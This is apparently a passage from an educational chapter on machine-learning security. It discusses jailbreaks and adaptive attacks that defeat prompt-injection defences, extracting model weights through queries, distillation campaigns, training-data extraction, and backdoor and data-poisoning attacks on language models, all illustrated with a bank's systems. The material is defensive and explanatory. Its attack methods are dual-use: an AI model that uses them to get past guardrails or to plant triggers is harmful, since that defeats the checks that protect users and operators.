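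Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The earlier attack moved 1,000 features by 0.01 each, a distance of about 0.32, so a certified radius of 0.64 would rule it out. But smoothing could not certify that radius for the linear model in that example. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.1, the input is only 0.16 from the boundary. Smoothing does not change a linear model's answers, and it would certify exactly that distance. To get a larger radius, developers have to build a model that classifies noisy inputs confidently.

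On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, with an ordinary accuracy of 44%. Later systems improved on these results by removing the noise before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) refined this approach.

Smoothing is slow because estimating pA takes thousands to tens of thousands of model runs per image, according to *LipNeXt* (2026). The estimate can also be wrong, and existing methods typically allow a false certificate in up to 0.1% of cases. *LipNeXt* instead limits how quickly the network's output can change with its input, which gives a guarantee without random sampling.

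No certificate of this kind would stop the ID.me fraudsters, because a mask changes a picture by far more than the certified distance. A certificate also guarantees only that changes within that distance won't alter the model's answer, which may have been wrong to begin with.

### Jailbreaks and attackers who adapt

Generative models face a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around their safeguards. As with an adversarial example, the attacker searches for an input that causes a particular error. But a jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to an original text, so there is no obvious distance within which to certify robustness. Attackers typically disguise a request as fiction or professional work, put it in an unusual form, or build up to it gradually over a long conversation.

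Developers often test their safeguards on a fixed collection of old attacks, which is a poor test because a real attacker can study the defence and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The researchers' automated attacks generated prompts, scored the results and used the best prompts to write new ones. More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break some of the defences.

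| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two; 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
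| Hidden checks for tampering | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

The summary claim of "above 90% for most" is correct, since attacks exceeded that success rate against nine of the twelve defenses, even without counting Data Sentinel and the stronger attack on MELON. MetaSecAlign had reported that 2% of a fixed, standard set of attacks succeeded, compared with 96% once the attacker adapted.

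Nasr and colleagues also compared people with an automated search on a subset of the tests. The people succeeded in 100% of them and the search in 69%. But the 100% means that at least one person in a large group broke each defence, so it doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the search.

These rates are not forecasts for the bank, because the attackers had large computing budgets and those attacking filters could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The tests also differed between defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is the best filter. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Newer models resist old attacks much better, but the agent swarms that Kurakin and colleagues built in 2026 got past these models too.

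An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 500 tries would succeed at least once 99% of the time. Because the bank's customers log in, it can limit attempts by suspending an account after a run of blocked requests. It could also withhold confidence scores and avoid explaining exactly why it blocked a request. These measures take away feedback that an adaptive attacker needs, though they don't improve the model.

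### NIST's proof about guardrails

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Apostol Vassilev, who also leads the work on the attack catalogue, wrote the proof. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May, and an earlier version, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), contains the full argument.

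Vassilev assumes that an organisation has a policy that forbids some prompts, and that its guardrails are a computer program that can confirm a statement only by checking a proof of it. In the first version of the theorem, prompts can be of any length. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth:

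1. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so they can't output all the forbidden prompts. Some forbidden prompts therefore have no program that short.
2. Suppose the guardrails could confirm this fact about one such prompt.
3. A program could then go through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until the guardrails accepted one, and output that prompt.
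4. This program would be short. It needs some fixed instructions and the number n, and even a million takes only 20 bits to write down.
5. A short program would then output a prompt that no short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the guardrails can never confirm the fact.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem limits what guardrails can prove about the length of the shortest program that produces a prompt, but guardrails only need to recognise that the prompt is forbidden. Suppose the bank's only rule is to block messages that contain 16 digits in a row, in case they are card numbers. Infinitely many messages break this rule, so the theorem applies, yet a few lines of code would catch every one.

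A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect filter. The list would be far too long to build, but that is a practical obstacle and does not follow from Gödel's logic.

The conclusion is more plausible for rules about meaning or consequences, such as "don't help with fraud", which no simple pattern captures. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves a limit that directly concerns safety. In its example, an assistant submits a plan to solve a puzzle and then open a safe. The plan is harmless only if the puzzle has no solution, and no finite set of checkable rules can settle every such case.

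The same work describes two ways around the limit. If plans have a time limit, a checker can decide every case, although for some plans it needs nearly all the time allowed. Instead of classifying every plan correctly, a gatekeeper can also approve only a limited set that it can check, as long as that set includes everything it must allow and nothing it must forbid. The short menu of actions suggested earlier for the bank's assistant could be such a set.

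NIST concludes from Vassilev's proof that organisations should treat AI security as ongoing work. It recommends that they constantly search for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This is meant to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. The proof does not rule this out, because it provides no method for finding a prompt that works.

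This is good advice, but the experiments by Nasr and colleagues support it better than the proof does. The proof doesn't show how many successful prompts exist, how much effort it takes to find one, or whether an update makes the next one harder to find. The experiments give reason to doubt updates in particular, because defences trained on known attacks failed against new ones. Updates are still worth making because they fix weaknesses that attackers already exploit, but limiting the damage helps even against attacks that nobody has seen before.

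### What EU law and the ISO/IEC standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, including the bank's credit model. These systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Providers must also have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, explicitly including adversarial examples.

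The words "appropriate" and "possible" leave the required level open. A provider has to state the accuracy and robustness for which it tested the system, but the Act sets no minimum for either and no size ε of input change that the system must withstand. Under the Act, the European Commission is to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring these properties. For now, the bank would have to argue that its level suits the risk, which it could do by listing which inputs an applicant can alter, how far a false value could move the score, and which values staff verify.

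The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a 2023 standard, explains how to use formal methods, which can prove that a network's output stays within certain bounds for a defined range of inputs. The organisation chooses the property to test and the range of inputs, and the series sets no general pass mark. The series would suit a bank that reads identity documents with a neural network. It is less useful for a credit formula with a dozen weights, because an analyst can calculate the largest possible shift in the score by hand.

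## Model extraction and leakage of training data

A fraudster can rehearse an evasion attack more easily on a private copy of the target model, and a competitor might want such a copy for its own business. "Model theft" can refer to several different losses, and a defence against one may do nothing about another:

- a copy of the model's behaviour, which someone makes by training another model on its answers
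- recovery of its parameters, meaning that someone works out the actual weights from the answers
- theft of the weight files from a server, a laptop or a supplier
- recovery of its training data, when someone finds out which records the model learned from or gets it to repeat them

"Model extraction" usually means either copying a model's behaviour or recovering its parameters, because both can be done through ordinary queries. When training data leaks, the people described in the records may be harmed more than the model's owner.

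### Solving for the weights of a credit model

Suppose the bank expands its credit model to 20 inputs and lets loan brokers query it online. For each applicant, the service returns the exact probability of default, p. The model calculates p from the weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant b, and a broker can reverse the calculation:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The broker chose every x and can calculate the left side, so the only unknowns are the 20 weights and b. Each query gives one linear equation, so 21 queries are enough to find them all if none of the equations follows from the others. Tramèr and colleagues described this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) and used it on Amazon's prediction service, where extracting one model took 650 queries.

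In the simplest version, the broker first sets every input to zero and gets p = 4.74%, so b = ln(0.0474/0.9526) = −3.0. The same query with one missed payment returns 8.32%, which the same formula converts to −2.4. A missed payment therefore has a weight of 0.6, and 19 more queries give the other weights.

Rounding helps less than one might expect. If the service returned whole percentages, the broker would see 5% and 8% and calculate a weight of 0.50. But a query with ten missed payments would return 95%, and dividing the larger difference in log-odds by ten would give a more accurate estimate of 0.59.

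The attack takes longer if the service returns only "approve" or "refuse", because the broker has to search for the income at which the answer changes. The broker starts with one income the model refuses and one it approves, tries the income halfway between them, and keeps halving the gap. Twenty halvings narrow a range of $1 million to about $1. If the answer changes at $40,000, and at $46,000 for an applicant with one more missed payment, the broker learns that a missed payment counts as much as $6,000 of income. The baseline search and one search for each of the other 19 inputs take about 400 queries in total.

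A copy of the bank's model built only from its decisions would approve and refuse the same people, but it couldn't give anyone's probability of default, which a competitor would need to set interest rates. If the bank doubled every weight and the cutoff, each applicant's score would be twice as far from the cutoff, but every decision would stay the same. The competitor therefore can't work out the scale of the weights from decisions alone, and without the scale it can't calculate the probabilities.

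### One layer of a commercial language model

A large language model has too many layers to be extracted by solving a single set of linear equations, but its last step is linear. This step turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues exploited this linearity in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

If a model's last layer turns 1,024 internal numbers into scores for 50,000 possible tokens, the scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways. The researchers collected full lists of scores for many prompts and counted how many of the lists were independent. The count stopped rising at 1,024, which is the model's width. The same calculation gave them the last layer's weights, except for the coordinates in which the model expresses its internal numbers.

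The services showed only the few most likely tokens but let customers raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores by raising each token's score in turn. They recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

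OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them. OpenAI stopped customers' adjustments from affecting the probabilities it displayed. The attack did not reach the deeper layers, which hold most of what a model has learned.

### How distillation works

A developer can copy a language model's behaviour without knowing its weights. In distillation, the developer sends many prompts to a strong model (the teacher), keeps the good answers, and fine-tunes a weaker model (the student) to predict those answers token by token. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

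Answers that include reasoning are especially valuable for training a student model because they contain every step of the solution, and the bare answer to a hard problem gives the student little to learn from. A developer can also have the teacher model grade the student's attempts and use the grades for further training.

The legal and political dispute is about distilling a model without its owner's permission. Most AI companies forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models, and some don't sell to certain countries.

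### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had tried to copy their models this way. According to the law and security publication Lawfare, Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

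Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. The table combines figures from two of its reports, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). An exchange is one request and its answer.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million | About 24,000 for MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek together |
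| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | See above |
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 | See above |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
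| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the figures as 28.8 million exchanges and more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two totals can't be added.

Anthropic says that two of the companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. The forwarded requests included working passwords and internal company documents. If the bank had used such a service, its customers' data could have reached two companies it had no contract with and ended up in a training set.

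On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It describes distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government probably knows about it.

Parts of the advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek copied models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that a White House official had made the same accusation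 in July. But the only distillation case involving Fable in Anthropic's September report is an attempt that Zhipu abandoned, and the report says Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Opus, an older line of models. The agencies may have had other evidence, but they don't explain the difference.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li quote the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that US companies also use. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It had not answered the Global Times in June either.

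The ministry is right about the technique, but that doesn't answer the allegations of fake accounts, stolen payment cards and secretly forwarded requests. The main accuser is a direct competitor, and outsiders can't inspect its account records, but Chinese sources provide some support. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job adverts and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. That makes large-scale distillation very likely, though it doesn't confirm Anthropic's count for any one company.

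The gains to student models are harder to establish. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with Z.ai who said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship model. But Z.ai released a smaller model that week and credited a new design for its performance.

### Telling copying from heavy use

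Extraction is hard to detect from the number of queries a single account sends. In the February cases, 24,000 accounts made 16 million exchanges, or about 670 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Moonshot's ten-day operation sent almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Those requests also looked genuine because real customers had written them.

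Anthropic therefore looks for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of similar prompts aimed at one ability. Honest customers can produce some of the same patterns. For example, if the bank tested a supplier's model for bias by sending the same request with thousands of different names, it would generate a large volume of repetitive, narrow traffic.

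Like a filter for prompt injections, a detector for model copying produces many false alarms because its targets are rare. If 3,500 of a provider's million accounts belonged to copiers, a detector with the same error rates as the bank's filter would flag 3,150 copiers and 9,965 honest customers. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers, but about three quarters of the customers given worse answers would then be honest, and they might never find out. Blocking an account or asking for identification at least gives an honest customer a chance to object.

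### Laws against distillation

The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that US computer-misuse and trade-secret laws are probably inadequate against large, state-linked campaigns. In April 2026, a House committee voted 43–0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and the White House issued a memorandum on the problem the next day. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

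The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but objects that its definition of extraction relies too heavily on violations of terms of service. Such a definition would give AI companies considerable power to decide what the law forbids, because they write the terms.

Later proposals are milder. One bill would let AI companies share information about attacks (Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026), and another, from October, would have NIST develop guidance on them (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). By mid-October, the US had put no company on its trade blacklist for distillation (CTB with Zhou Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced US chips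 in overseas data centres, but it doesn't regulate distillation.

### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can be harmful even if the attacker already has the record. For example, if a bank trained a model only on customers in debt counselling, anyone who worked out that a neighbour's record was in the training data would learn that the neighbour had been in debt trouble.

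The attack works because training lowers a model's penalty on the examples it is trained on, often by more than on similar unseen examples. Suppose the bank's assistant gives a complaint an average penalty of 1.2 per token. The attacker trains several comparison models without that complaint, and they give it average penalties between 2.0 and 2.4 per token. The complaint was then probably in the assistant's fine-tuning data. Without the comparison models, the attacker couldn't tell a memorised text from one that is easy to predict.

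Membership inference works much less well on the enormous datasets used to pretrain language models. Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that attacks on such data barely beat guessing in most settings. Pretraining usually uses each text only once or a few times, and many texts outside the training data closely resemble ones inside it. Hayes and colleagues tried a stronger attack in 2025, which involved training many comparison models. In realistic settings, it had a less than 70% chance of ranking a random member above a random non-member, compared with 50% for guessing. A bank that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand customer-service conversations has more reason to worry about those conversations, since fine-tuning may go over each one several times.

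### Getting a model to repeat its training data

Verbatim extraction is more obviously harmful, because the attacker doesn't need to have the text beforehand. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data, some with people's contact details.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether commercial safeguards prevent the extraction of training data. The researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% without the researchers having to bypass safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%. The percentages aren't a ranking because the settings differed between models. Newer models have since replaced all four.

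A famous book is also an extreme case because the internet contains many copies and quotations of it. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models reproduced a passage about 1,000 times as often when it appeared ten times in the training data instead of once. Removing duplicates is therefore an easy precaution. The bank should look especially for account numbers that recur in long email threads.

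The bank can also measure memorisation by planting a made-up secret, known as a canary. Before fine-tuning, staff add a sentence with a random six-digit code. Afterwards they compute the model's penalty for that sentence with each of the million possible codes, and rank the codes from lowest penalty to highest:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is about 20 bits and the model has memorised it. If it ranks near 500,000, its exposure is about 1 bit, which is what chance would produce. Low exposure is reassuring only about text that appears in the training data as often as the planted code did.

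### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The definition limits how well membership inference can work. If an attacker wrongly identifies 1% of non-members as members, they can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of members when ε = 1, and about 20% when ε = 3. At ε = 8 the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees almost nothing, although real attacks usually identify far fewer members than the limit allows.

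To achieve this, the training program calculates how each record would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed limit. It then sums the changes and adds enough random noise to hide any single record's contribution. This requires more computation and makes the model less accurate. In 2025, Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, this way with ε of at most 2. It performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, and Google detected no memorisation in its tests.

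Under-represented groups can also lose the most accuracy, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2019. Shrinking affects unusual records most, and noise obscures patterns that only a few records support. The 400 recent immigrants among the bank's 20,000 borrowers could be affected in this way, so the bank would have to repeat its fairness tests after adding this protection.

If the differential privacy guarantee covers one conversation and a customer had 20, the ε for that customer can be 20 times as large. The bank should therefore set the guarantee per customer, after removing names and account numbers. Differential privacy protects only training data, so it wouldn't stop an injected instruction from making the assistant send out an account record.

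### What each defence stops

| Defence | Copied behaviour | Recovered parameters | Stolen weight files | Recovered training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query limits | Slow it down; many accounts get around them | Little use for small models | No effect | Slow down bulk extraction |
| Coarser outputs | Help if they hide reasoning | Make it harder, often much harder | No effect | Weaken membership inference |
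| Detection of suspicious use | Raises the copier's costs | Can catch unusual queries | No effect | Can catch repeated attempts |
| Watermarks | Can provide evidence afterwards | Little use | Can help identify a stolen copy | No effect |
| Weight security | No effect | No effect | Main defence | Prevents attacks that need the weights |
| Differential privacy | No effect | No effect | Limits what a thief learns about individuals | Main defence during training |

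Query limits are least useful for the credit model, because any practical limit for brokers would be at least 21 queries. The bank would do better to return only decisions and check that each query concerns a real applicant. Coarser output is a more awkward defence for a language model, because customers are paying for the text. Anthropic now has Claude show a summary of its reasoning instead of the full reasoning. This deprives copiers of the most useful training material, but it also makes it harder for customers to check how the model reached an answer.

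A watermark in text is a slight statistical preference for certain words, which readers don't notice but a program can detect. Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that a model trained on another model's watermarked text can pick up traces of this preference, even if only 5% of its training text had the watermark. The original model's owner could use these traces as evidence in a dispute, but they can't undo the copying. A copier can also weaken the watermark by having another model rewrite the text.

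### Weight theft and the EU Code of Practice

Someone who steals a model's weight files gets an exact copy of the model and can run it without limits, monitoring or safeguards. Weights can leak without a sophisticated attack. In 2023, Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

A large model's size gives some protection against theft of its weights. If outgoing traffic is capped at one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights takes more than 11 days, which gives staff time to notice. A bank's credit model with only a few parameters can be copied almost instantly, so the bank has to rely on controlling who can see it.

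The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security measures apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to withstand, including at least outside groups without state backing and insiders, and protect the model accordingly. For weights that a company hasn't released, the measures include:

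- a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- encryption in storage and in transit
- access only for people and software that need it, with regular reviews
- background checks on people with access, and safeguards against a model copying itself out
- outside security reviews and tests by people who try to break in

A signatory may use other measures if they achieve the same goal. The obligation ends once the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

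The Code lets each company choose its own security goal above that minimum, so two signatories could prepare for very different attackers. Its measures against weight theft would also have done little to stop the 2026 campaigns, because the copiers needed only the models' answers. The bank's assistant falls outside these rules, and most of its weights are public anyway. The bank should still keep the fine-tuned files private, because anyone who obtained them could search them for memorised customer conversations without querying the assistant.

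## Risks from transfer learning, outside data and suppliers

Few organisations build a machine-learning system alone. The bank made its customer assistant by transfer learning, which means adapting a model that someone has already trained for another purpose. The downloaded model, the software packages that run it and any purchased data are third-party components, meaning they come from outside the organisation. The bank can inherit flaws from any of them, including unintended ones such as bias in the original training text.

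### From the publisher to production

Tampering can start before the publisher trains the model. Language models learn from text that programs collect from the public web, where anyone can post a page. An attacker who poisons this text often wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. An assistant with a backdoor might follow the bank's rules in every conversation until a message contains a certain odd phrase.

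The publisher then uploads the model to a public repository such as Hugging Face. An attacker who steals the publisher's password can replace the files, and an impostor can upload an altered copy under a similar name. In 2023, Mithril Security edited an open model to name the wrong person as the first on the moon, then uploaded it under the name of the original publisher, EleutherAI, with one letter missing. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard test, so a bank that checked only general ability would not have noticed the change.

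Opening a downloaded model can run malicious code. Many model files use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Those instructions can include any command, and they run when someone loads the file. In 2025, ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that connected the user's computer to an attacker's. The repository's scanner missed them because the files were deliberately broken and it could not fully scan them, but Python ran the malicious commands before it reached the damaged part. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and a short description, although some models in these formats still require users to run the publisher's own code.

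Attackers can also get in through software packages. For several days in December 2022, people who installed a test version of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, on Linux also received a malicious package. It had the same name as a genuine component, and the installer took the attacker's copy from a public index instead of the genuine one from PyTorch's own index. The package sent login keys and other private files to the attacker.

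Fine-tuning brings in more outside material. Customers wrote half of every conversation in the bank's training set, and a contractor may have written or labelled some of the replies.

Once the assistant is running, its weights change only when staff replace them. Customers of a hosted model lack this protection, because the provider can change the model overnight. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A provider might also send requests to a different company's model, as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did.

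### Why adaptation can leave a flaw in place

Fine-tuning changes a weight only if the change lowers the penalty on the fine-tuning examples. In a credit formula like the bank's, the slope of the penalty with respect to one weight is:

slope = (p − y) × x

Here x is the input that the weight multiplies, p is the predicted probability of default, and y is 1 for a borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid.

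Suppose the bank had bought its credit model from a vendor, and a dishonest employee there had added an input with a weight of −6 that equals 1 only when the applicant's stated income ends in 37 cents. For an applicant with a weighted sum of 1, the model predicts a 73% chance of default. If the same applicant states an income ending in 37 cents, the sum drops to −5 and the predicted chance to 0.7%. The bank then retrains the model on its 20,000 past loans, none of which has such an income. Because the added input is 0 in every record, the slope of the error with respect to its weight is always 0, and the weight stays at exactly −6.

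An analyst would spot a strange input among a dozen, but in a large network, the backdoor depends on many weights that the network also uses for its normal task. Fine-tuning changes those weights and may weaken the backdoor by accident, but it doesn't directly train the network to ignore the trigger unless the trigger appears in the data.

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed that a backdoor can survive transfer learning. They trained a detector of US road signs to read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign, which it did more than 90% of the time. They then retrained it to recognise Swedish signs. The sticker no longer produced one particular wrong answer, but it still reduced accuracy by 25% on average. They had retrained only the last layers and kept the earlier ones, which detect shapes and colours. This was common practice and saves a lot of computation,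 but it also helps a backdoor survive.

A parent model without a backdoor can still expose models adapted from it to attack. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018), Wang and colleagues altered one person's photograph until the early layers of a public face-recognition model produced nearly the same internal numbers as they did for someone else's photograph. A company's adapted model that keeps those layers then identifies the altered photograph as the other person, because its later layers receive nearly the same numbers. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against one face-recognition model but worked far less well against a model whose developers had retrained every layer.

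### How much poison an attacker needs

Both of those experiments used image models that are small by today's standards. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of a language model's training data. Researchers had assumed so, which would make large models very hard to poison.

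The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

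Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked.

These experiments don't establish that 250 web pages could compromise a finished commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, the models were much smaller than today's best, and the researchers didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text in a related experiment, the backdoor slowly weakened. The poisoned pages would also have to get past the publisher's filters. Still, the amount of data an attacker must control no longer looks like much of an obstacle.

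### When clean data makes poison stronger

The 2025 experiments suggested that clean data makes little difference, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which poisoned examples work only when mixed with clean ones.

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, so its answers contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered 72% of questions from "Michael" in German, and none from anyone else. Longer training doesn't explain this, because training for equally long on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone produced no German.

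Training on a model's outputs can pass on a trait that isn't visible in them, but usually only between copies of the same model. Clarke and colleagues therefore repeated the test in settings that don't rely on the models being copies. In one, which closely resembled BadNets, they trained a small network on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled higher digits. The network misread 9.8% of patched higher digits as 7. After they added 9,000 clean images of the lower digits to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

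The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. Qwen3-8B was trained on examples of cheating on tasks, all with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. With that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. The figure rose to 15.7% when four fifths of the training examples were clean. Under an ordinary instruction, it stayed near the untrained model's 4.3%.

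The researchers' explanation is that the poisoned data leaves it unclear what the German goes with. The name Michael and the number task always appear together, and training can fit the data with smaller changes by linking German to the task. Ordinary questions don't involve the task, so the German never shows. Clean lists break the link to the task and leave the name as the best predictor. A simplified statistical model gives the share L of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

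L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here, n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and c represents how strongly it resists linking the trait to the trigger. With 5,000 poisoned examples, a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. With unrelated clean data, q is 0 and L stays at 3%. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the fact that 76% is close to the measured 72% is not evidence for the explanation.

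The two studies are compatible. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, every dataset had equal numbers of poisoned questions and harmful questions that lacked the trigger and were followed by refusals, so the contrast that Clarke and colleagues found important was always present.

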